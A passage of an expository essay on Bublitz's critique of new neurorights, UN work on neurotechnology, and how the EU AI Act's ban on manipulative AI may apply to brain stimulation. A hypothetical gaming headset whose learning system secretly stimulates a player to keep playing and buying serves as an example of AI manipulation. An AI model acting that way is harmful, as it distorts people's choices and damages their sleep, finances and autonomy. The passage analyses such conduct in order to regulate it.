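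He also warned against hype, and guessed in 2022 that these technologies would take another decade to cause widespread human rights concerns. By 2025 he suggested that a moratorium on non-medical brain implants might be necessary. This is consistent with his position, since a moratorium is ordinary regulation and not a new human right, but he seemed to see the issue as more urgent than he had in 2022.

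### Free will and mental privacy under Alston's criteria

Bublitz tests the individual rights against criteria that the human rights lawyer Philip Alston put forward in 1984. A new human right should, among other things:

- express a value of fundamental importance
- matter throughout a world with many different value systems
- fit existing human rights law without just repeating it
- be able to win very broad international agreement
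- be precise enough for people to identify the resulting rights and duties

The right to free will is too imprecise. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what free will is, and they also dispute "ultimate control". Sceptics say that nobody has such control, because every decision either results from causes that predate the person's birth or involves chance, which the person does not control either. A court would have to take sides before it could say what the right required. Bublitz thinks a right against manipulation would be more sensible. The law already has rules on matters such as undue influence, though they may be unsystematic and have loopholes. Improving them requires a theory of which influences count as manipulation, and declaring a right to free will does not provide one.

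Bublitz agrees that mental privacy is important and considers it the only one of the five proposed rights precise enough to support claims in concrete cases. He rejects it as a new right because it repeats existing law. Treaties protect privacy in general, and a general right covers its particular applications, so the mind needs no separate right, just as the bedroom needs none. He cites the 1890 article that founded the modern American law of privacy, which already described people's right to decide how far to communicate their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". In his view, the open questions concern the limits of mental privacy, such as when the police may override it.

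This second conclusion is less secure. Bublitz admits that compelling doctrinal or symbolic reasons can make it useful to split a new right off from an existing one. The EU Charter similarly protects personal data and private life in separate articles. Alston's criteria don't settle whether brain data deserve the same treatment, which is a question of judgment.

Bublitz deals with the other three more briefly. He finds "personal identity" too vague, and he doubts that countries could agree on augmentation or that they should have uniform rules for it. He says algorithmic bias belongs in the regulation of artificial intelligence, and asks why people should have a right against biased algorithms but not against biased humans.

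### Supporters, other critics and a joint paper

Marcello Ienca's defence of neurorights is more developed than the Initiative's. In 2017 he and Roberto Andorno concluded that existing human rights are necessary but may not be sufficient. They proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They argued that European case law on mental integrity protects people against mental illness and trauma but not against unauthorised interference in general. A right to psychological continuity would cover unnoticed influences that cause no injury, such as some neuromarketing. Hertz replies that the right to private life may cover interferences too mild to count as inhuman treatment, a possibility Ienca and Andorno did not discuss.

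The gap they describe is much like the one Bublitz and Merkel found in criminal law, so the dispute is mainly about the remedy. On that too, Ienca is closer to Bublitz than their labels suggest. He defines neurorights as "ethical, legal, social, or natural principles", which is much broader than the binding legal rights that Bublitz criticizes. The Council of Europe, for which Ienca wrote a report in 2021, says he called for reform but suggested that adapting how existing rights are interpreted could achieve it. Ienca thanked both Bublitz and Yuste in that report.

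Hertz reaches Bublitz's conclusion by reading Article 18 even more broadly. She argues that "thought" can cover all neural activity, partly because any interference with neurons might affect the outcome of someone's thinking. She adds that people ordinarily call even an idea about buying shoes a thought. On this reading, existing law already provides a solid basis for governing neurotechnology.

In *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, Rainey (2023) also opposes new rights, but for reasons that should worry Bublitz. He uses the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between claim-rights and privileges. A claim-right gives someone else a corresponding duty, whereas a privilege means only that others have no right to stop the person who holds it. Rainey argues that mental integrity cannot be a claim-right because nobody has a general legal duty to keep other people's minds in order.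 For example, people mislead each other out of ignorance, and no law could require them not to. He concludes that norms of reasoning should protect the mind and that data protection law should deal with neurotechnology.

If Rainey is right, Bublitz's reading of mental integrity is also mistaken, as is the criminal offence he based on it. But Rainey's examples show only that a duty to prevent every bad influence would be absurd. They do not rule out the narrower duty Bublitz defends, which is not to interfere severely.

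Bublitz, Ienca, Andorno and Rainey all co-wrote *Minding Rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023). The paper distinguishes three positions, which are that new rights are necessary, that new interpretations of existing rights are enough, and that the law needs neither. Bublitz holds the second. The co-authors took no common position on whether new rights were needed, and instead examined what existing law covers. They found an explicit basis for mental integrity, and implicit protection for mental privacy in the rights to privacy, freedom of thought and freedom of expression. They found no explicit basis for cognitive liberty.

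### The new right Bublitz had proposed himself

Two years before *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz had argued for a new human right of his own. His 2020 chapter on the "nascent right" to psychological integrity and mental self-determination appeared in a handbook of new human rights. As Hertz summarises it, the right has four parts:

- Nobody has a claim on another person's state of mind, so people have such duties only if they accept them, as drivers accept a duty to be sober.
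- Nobody may intervene in another person's brain.
- Nobody may punish people for their thoughts, beliefs or opinions.
- Nobody has to disclose their thoughts.

The right would cover the whole mind, including emotions, and would allow exceptions. Bublitz described it as a combination of existing rights, mainly mental integrity and freedom of thought, but said it had to become an independent right to provide better protection.

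Bublitz's proposed right to mental self-determination conflicts with his later standards. In 2022 he rejected a separate right to mental privacy because existing law already implied it, and a right assembled from existing rights is open to the same objection. Hertz makes this objection, arguing that if freedom of thought covers all neural activity, mental self-determination provides no higher level of protection. In the 2025 interview Bublitz also warned that new rights might be weaker than existing ones. Mental self-determination would have been weaker than freedom of thought in one respect, because it was not absolute.

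He could fairly reply that he had done the work he found missing from the Initiative's proposal. He derived the right he proposed from existing provisions and presented it to human rights scholars, and the same handbook includes a critical response by Sabine Michalowski. That would justify how he made his proposal, but it wouldn't show that an independent right is needed.

He seems to have changed his mind about that need. When he listed rights for scholars to develop in 2022, he named privacy, security of the person, mental integrity and freedom of thought, but not mental self-determination. His 2024 article, whose title and opening appear in barnoldlaw's *Neurotech* (2025), is about "restating and reaffirming the multi-layered protection of the person". The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) cites the article for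 the view that interpreting existing rights broadly, with standards for implementing them, is better than creating new ones. He thus drew on much the same material in 2024 as in his 2020 chapter, but did not make a separate right out of it.

The two positions are reasonably compatible when it comes to protecting people from others, but they are hard to reconcile on the other half of mental self-determination, the freedom to alter one's own mind with drugs or devices. The Advisory Committee notes that international human rights law does not currently grant this freedom as a right. Bublitz would need either a new right or a very broad reading of an existing one to secure it.

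### The course the United Nations chose

In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study neurotechnology and any "gaps" in human rights protection. The committee reported in August 2024 and cited Bublitz's 2024 article three times: on human dignity, on the need to clarify freedom of thought, and as its only reference for the case against new rights. He was not in the group that drafted the report, and his visible influence on it comes from these citations.

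The committee mostly agreed with him. It found that human rights provide an "adequate and flexible" framework, but that the UN needs to clarify and adapt the standards. It recommended non-binding guidelines focused particularly on freedom of thought, and asked the UN's treaty bodies to prioritize new commentary on Article 18. But it credited the neurorights proposal with showing how urgent this work was. The four themes it suggested for adapting existing rights are almost the same as the four rights that Ienca and Andorno had proposed.

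The UN Human Rights Council followed this course in April 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Neurotechnology and human rights* without a vote. It asked the committee to draft guidelines for "applying the existing human rights framework" to neurotechnology. In his interview that summer, Bublitz called the idea of neurorights "misguided" and said UN bodies were right to develop existing rights instead.

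The guidelines are due at the Council's 64th session, which should fall in early 2027 if the Council keeps to its usual calendar. The UN human rights office has meanwhile begun work on neurotechnology in the administration of justice. The Advocates for Human Rights lists the office's call for submissions to a report by the Secretary-General, with a deadline of 9 March 2026. Bublitz's absolute ban would restrict states most in criminal justice, because it would deny them evidence from a suspect's thoughts however serious the crime.

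## Rules for AI and brain devices, and advice to international bodies

Neurotechnology increasingly relies on AI to interpret brain signals and set the timing and strength of brain stimulation. The European Union's AI Act, in effect since August 2024, applies to the AI in many brain devices, though it does not regulate neurotechnology as such. *Implications of the novel EU AI Act for neurotechnologies* (Bublitz, Molnár-Gábor and Soekadar, 2024) outlines the provisions that affect neuroscience research and practice. The Act is a good test of Bublitz's view that general laws can adequately regulate new devices.

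The EU AI Act covers only systems that draw inferences from their input, as machine learning does. It therefore applies to a brain stimulator that learns from the wearer's brain signals when to switch on, but not to one that delivers the same current on a fixed schedule, because that device only follows rules people wrote. The Act exempts military and national security uses, research and development before a product reaches the market, and people's private use of AI. Its strictest rules are the bans in Article 5, which have applied since 2 February 2025.

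### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) bans certain AI systems that manipulate people's decisions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains its conditions with the help of the European Commission's guidelines. A system must meet all of them:

- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
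- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide as they otherwise would not have.
- The changed behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for the viewer to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Manipulation can count even if nobody intended it, since an AI system may learn it without being instructed to. Regulators need to prove only that the system can impair decisions through such techniques, not that a particular person would have decided differently.

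The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, its duration and the victims' vulnerability. Advertising that appeals to emotions remains lawful if it is transparent and accurate. The guidelines also give the example of a lawful music service, which detects listeners' moods and picks songs to match while avoiding too much depressing material.

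### Brain stimulation as a subliminal technique

Bublitz, Kellmeyer and Molnár-Gábor (2025), in *Brain stimulation may be a subliminal technique*, argue that the AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques may cover electrical brain stimulation. The word "subliminal" usually refers to something the brain perceives without the person's awareness, which fits stimulation poorly because it can act on neurons without the person perceiving anything. Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, cites their article for the point that stimulation can bypass rational control and alter behaviour. They exclude devices that only record brain activity, since recording does not itself change what anyone does.

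The Act's preamble supports them. Recital 29 mentions "machine-brain interfaces" as a possible aid to subliminal techniques, and the Commission's guidelines also mention neurotechnology. The purpose of the ban also supports them. If the law forbids a hidden image because viewers cannot scrutinise it, it would be odd to permit an electric current that people have even less chance to resist. Bublitz distinguished direct from indirect interventions out of the same concern with control.

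A hypothetical gaming headset learns from a player's brain signals when he is about to stop, then applies a weak current that makes him want to continue. The manufacturer mentions this only deep in the terms of use. The headset contains a learning system and is on the market, so it meets the first condition. The player may feel a tingle but cannot tell that the current is prolonging his wish to play, so the technique is subliminal if Bublitz and his co-authors are right. The player stays up hours longer than he intended and buys extras he would not otherwise have bought, which is a material distortion.

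If the manufacturer is cleared, it will most likely be because the harm condition is not met. One late night would not be sufficient harm, but months of lost sleep or serious debt probably would. Psychological harm is particularly hard to judge in advance because, as Elizalde Carranza notes, it may appear only after some time.

The Commission's own example is less helpful. In it, a game uses a brain-reading headset and AI to make players unknowingly reveal sensitive information, such as bank details. Elizalde Carranza objects that this is an example of reading a brain, whereas the ban concerns changing behaviour.

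Chaudhuri (2025), in *Playing with the Brain*, sees the ban as a logical consequence of the absolute protection of thought in human rights law. He points out that the ban makes no general exception for people who consent and the preamble exempts only medical treatment. But Article 5(1)(a) has a threshold of significant harm, which an absolute right would not have. The article also protects decisions rather than minds as such, so the ban would not obviously apply if a headset secretly kept someone in a strange mood for weeks without changing any of their choices. The crime that Bublitz and Merkel proposed in 2014 might cover that case.

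The preamble says that the ban should not affect lawful medical practices. According to Elizalde Carranza, Bublitz and colleagues found it unclear whether this exemption covers treatment that doctors impose on patients against their will, a question important to Bublitz's work.

### Influence, manipulation and consent

In his 2025 interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, Bublitz said that the EU had struggled to separate persuasion from undue influence in the AI Act, and that any definition would depend on context. He would ask how much control people have over an intervention, how aware they are of it, and whether it bypasses rational thinking. More generally, he would ask whether it respects people as self-controlled beings or exploits their weaknesses. He also considers the aim of the intervention relevant.

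He admitted that these criteria leave many grey areas. He therefore prefers a simpler rule for interventions in the brain, which would prohibit them without the person's consent except in extraordinary circumstances. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), this rule does not require anyone to show significant harm, so it would forbid the gaming headset's hidden stimulation from the first evening.

The default rule allows exceptions, which seems inconsistent with the "non-negotiable red lines" that Bublitz also wanted for thoughts. Most likely, the default rule covers interventions in the mind generally, including moods and capacities that fall under mental integrity, while the red lines protect thought, where he accepts no exceptions. He did not spell out this distinction, and it may be hard to apply because changing a mood often changes what a person thinks.

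Bublitz did not discuss chatbots in the interview. His default ban concerns interventions in the brain, whereas chatbots use verbal persuasion, which he generally presumes to be permissible. His views on brain stimulation do not establish that he wants to prohibit persuasive chatbots or that he considers them harmless.

### Mind probing

Other parts of Article 5 restrict mind reading. One bans AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour) in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Another bans AI that uses such data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, or sexual orientation. Elizalde Carranza argues that biometric data can include brain signals.

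The ban on inferring emotions does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so an employer may monitor drivers for tiredness. Elizalde Carranza doubts that this distinction is clear and quotes Bublitz's observation that all emotions "have some bodily basis".

A larger gap concerns what companies may infer outside work and school. A brain signal called the P300 can show whether someone finds an image or word familiar. Elizalde Carranza mentions studies that used neurotechnology to deduce private information such as where people live and which bank they use. These bans probably would not apply to a games company that collected such facts from its customers, because neither fact is on the Act's list of sensitive characteristics and the company would be operating outside work and school. Data protection law would still apply.

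Bublitz argued for criminalising "mind probing" in "Banning Biometric Mind Reading" (2024). The offence would complement the one he proposed with Merkel, which mainly concerns altering minds. In the interview he again suggested that severe interference might require new criminal offences.

Any rule against revealing thoughts without consent has to define consent, which is difficult. A paralysed patient may agree to an implant that turns her inner speech into text so that she can talk to her family, without agreeing to share every sentence she thinks. Elizalde Carranza warns that without adequate safeguards, such a device could decode speech the patient meant to keep private.

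### EU device rules and a moratorium on implants

The EU also regulates some brain devices directly, through two regulations passed in December 2022 on non-invasive brain stimulators for purposes such as gaming, well-being and enhancement. Bublitz and Ligthart (2024), in *The new regulation of non-medical neurotechnologies in the European Union*, remark that the regulations passed without much attention. They put such stimulators in the highest risk class for medical devices. Manufacturers must analyse psychological risks and long-term changes in brain functioning, and eliminate or reduce them as far as possible. The Commission later held a consultation on the devices' health risks, which closed in February 2026. The European Office of Cyprus' notice, *Public consultation*, says that information on their non-medical use is limited and mentions concerns about people using home-made stimulators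 unsupervised.

The EU postponed rules for implants. In a 2025 paper proposing a moratorium, Bublitz and colleagues found no country with clear, specific and appropriate rules for implants that healthy people might buy. These implants are not yet on sale, but Bublitz and his colleagues take companies' stated ambitions seriously. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, is testing its device on people with disabilities and eventually wants to offer implants to everyone. Musk says they will increase the bandwidth between people and computers "by several orders of magnitude".

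Bublitz and colleagues find talk of bandwidth misleading because implants also open new routes into and out of the brain. Recordings may reveal processes that the person neither controls nor knows about, and stimulation bypasses the senses. Closer connections might also worsen problems that they associate with existing digital technology, such as weaker attention and compulsive use.

They make three proposals. The first is a Mental Impact Assessment, which every non-medical implant would have to undergo before going on sale. Researchers would test the implant under realistic conditions for harmful mental effects, including subtle effects on thought and emotion. Ordinary clinical trials might miss these, so they suggest also interviewing users in detail about their experience. Patients who already have implants could provide evidence, although consumers may use devices more often, in different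 ways and without a doctor's supervision. Monitoring would continue after the launch because some effects appear only when many people use a device or use it for years.

Second, they propose a moratorium on selling invasive non-medical devices until the assessment works, researchers better understand the effects on individuals and society, and effective regulators exist. They set no date and concede that developing the assessment may take years. Third, they propose banning such implants for children, whose brains are still developing. In the body of the paper, they extend this ban to non-medical brain devices generally, but would lift it for devices that prove largely free of risk.

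Much of the reasoning draws on the example of smartphones. Billions of people adopted them before anyone had good long-term studies of their mental effects, which researchers still dispute. Once smartphones were so widely used, restrictions were very difficult to introduce. Another example is the lawsuits by Canadian school boards against social media companies over products allegedly designed for compulsive use. Such cases take years and begin only after the harm has occurred.

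Bublitz and colleagues admit that brain surgery is unlikely to spread as smartphones did. They also accept that the evidence of harm from digital technology is inconclusive, but argue that uncertainty is a reason for precaution, since people cannot make an informed choice about unknown risks. That is a fair reply, but the comparison raises a problem for their proposed moratorium. If researchers cannot agree on the effects of smartphones after years of mass use, a study of a few hundred implant users before launch may not settle much either. The moratorium could then last indefinitely, unless regulators decide how much uncertainty they will accept. Bublitz and colleagues invite discussion of the criteria for lifting it.

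### Objections to the moratorium

Bublitz and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that testing would be expensive and that only the largest companies could afford to compete if they had to pay for all of it. They suggest public funding, with mandatory publication of the results. They do not estimate the cost or explain why taxpayers should help bring enhancement products to market.

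A moratorium might also obstruct research. The authors reply that theirs would affect only the sale of non-medical devices, which have so far been peripheral to the field. They acknowledge that the EU's 2022 rules also covered research equipment and angered neuroscientists, and they treat this as a warning. The distinction between medical and non-medical devices may still cause problems in practice. Neuralink's trials with patients are, in the authors' words, "intermediate steps" towards devices for people without disabilities, so a moratorium would probably reduce the commercial reward for some medical research.

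The objection from consumer choice is the most difficult for Bublitz, because the right to mental self-determination he defends includes the freedom to change one's own mind. He and his co-authors reply that competition can make choice less free. If some employees get implants that help them concentrate, their colleagues may feel they must do the same to keep their jobs, much as athletes feel pressure to take drugs when rivals do. This argument supports rules for workplaces, but it is a weaker reason to stop a retired person from buying an implant for pleasure. In that case, they must rely on the unknown risks and on their judgment that society has no pressing need for such devices.

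They concede that moratoria have a mixed record. They count the one on altering the genes of human embryos as a success, but say others have had little effect or held back useful innovation. They also acknowledge that some scientists reject the line between invasive and non-invasive devices, but defend it as practical because implants tend to be more powerful.

### Who owns an AI inside a person

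Bublitz asked in the title of a 2022 article whether artificial intelligence might become part of the person. In the moratorium paper, Bublitz and colleagues consider this question for implants whose software learns from the brain and adjusts itself, sometimes without the user's control. They write that, on many accounts, an implant that works with the brain in this way becomes part of the person in a strict sense, as an organ is.

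Ordinary ownership then becomes a problem, because a company that still owned the implant could charge a monthly fee for it or decide how it works. The authors respond with the principle that nobody can own another person's body or any part of it, which they trace to the abolition of slavery. They want lawmakers to apply this principle to implants and to tell the industry early, since it may affect business models.

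The principle works best for the physical device and for control over how it operates. Its meaning for the software is less obvious. Thousands of people might have copies of the same program in their heads, and a company could hold the copyright without owning their bodies. Yet copyright could still let the company prevent a user from repairing or modifying her own implant, which is the kind of control that worries the authors. The authors ask whether manufacturers should keep intellectual property rights but do not work out an answer. The problem also arises for patients, whom the moratorium would not affect.

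### Advice to international bodies

Bublitz's documented advisory work is limited. The clearest example is his work on *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on freedom of thought and AI from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). In its acknowledgements, *Think Again* thanks Bublitz and five other people for reviewing drafts and "offering important contributions". It does not specify what he contributed, so it is evidence of the office's views and not of his. A footnote cites his article on mind probing for its discussion of gaps in EU law.

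The brief recommends that OSCE states pass laws to protect freedom of thought and other rights where AI is involved, and make human rights impact assessments standard practice. These assessments should consider freedom of thought as a separate right. ODIHR also wants states to:

- collect data on whether AI systems comply with human rights
- support work to clarify freedom of thought, for example by asking UN bodies for new commentary
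- teach people to think critically in a world increasingly shaped by AI
- train those who build and use AI in ethics and human rights
- protect independent media and hold genuine public debates on these technologies

The brief recommends strict regulation of neurotechnology that avoids the business model of social media. It also calls for immediate regulation of chatbots, including bans on certain uses.

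Bublitz also co-wrote a comment in *Nature Mental Health* on disability rights and the Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's 194 member states agreed on the non-binding text in 2025 but could not resolve how to treat enhancement, according to Bublitz and his colleagues, who argue that a moratorium would give countries time to decide. They also argue that the Recommendation cannot achieve its aims without the Mental Impact Assessment and the ban for children.

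They believe many governments could support a moratorium. Chinese guidelines from 2024 allow research on enhancement but call for moderation and strict regulation, and an inter-American declaration contains a principle that would restrict cognitive enhancement to therapy. These positions differ, and neither amounts to a moratorium. Their proposal includes no plan for what to do if the United States, where Neuralink is based and the rules are looser than in the EU or China, declines to join.
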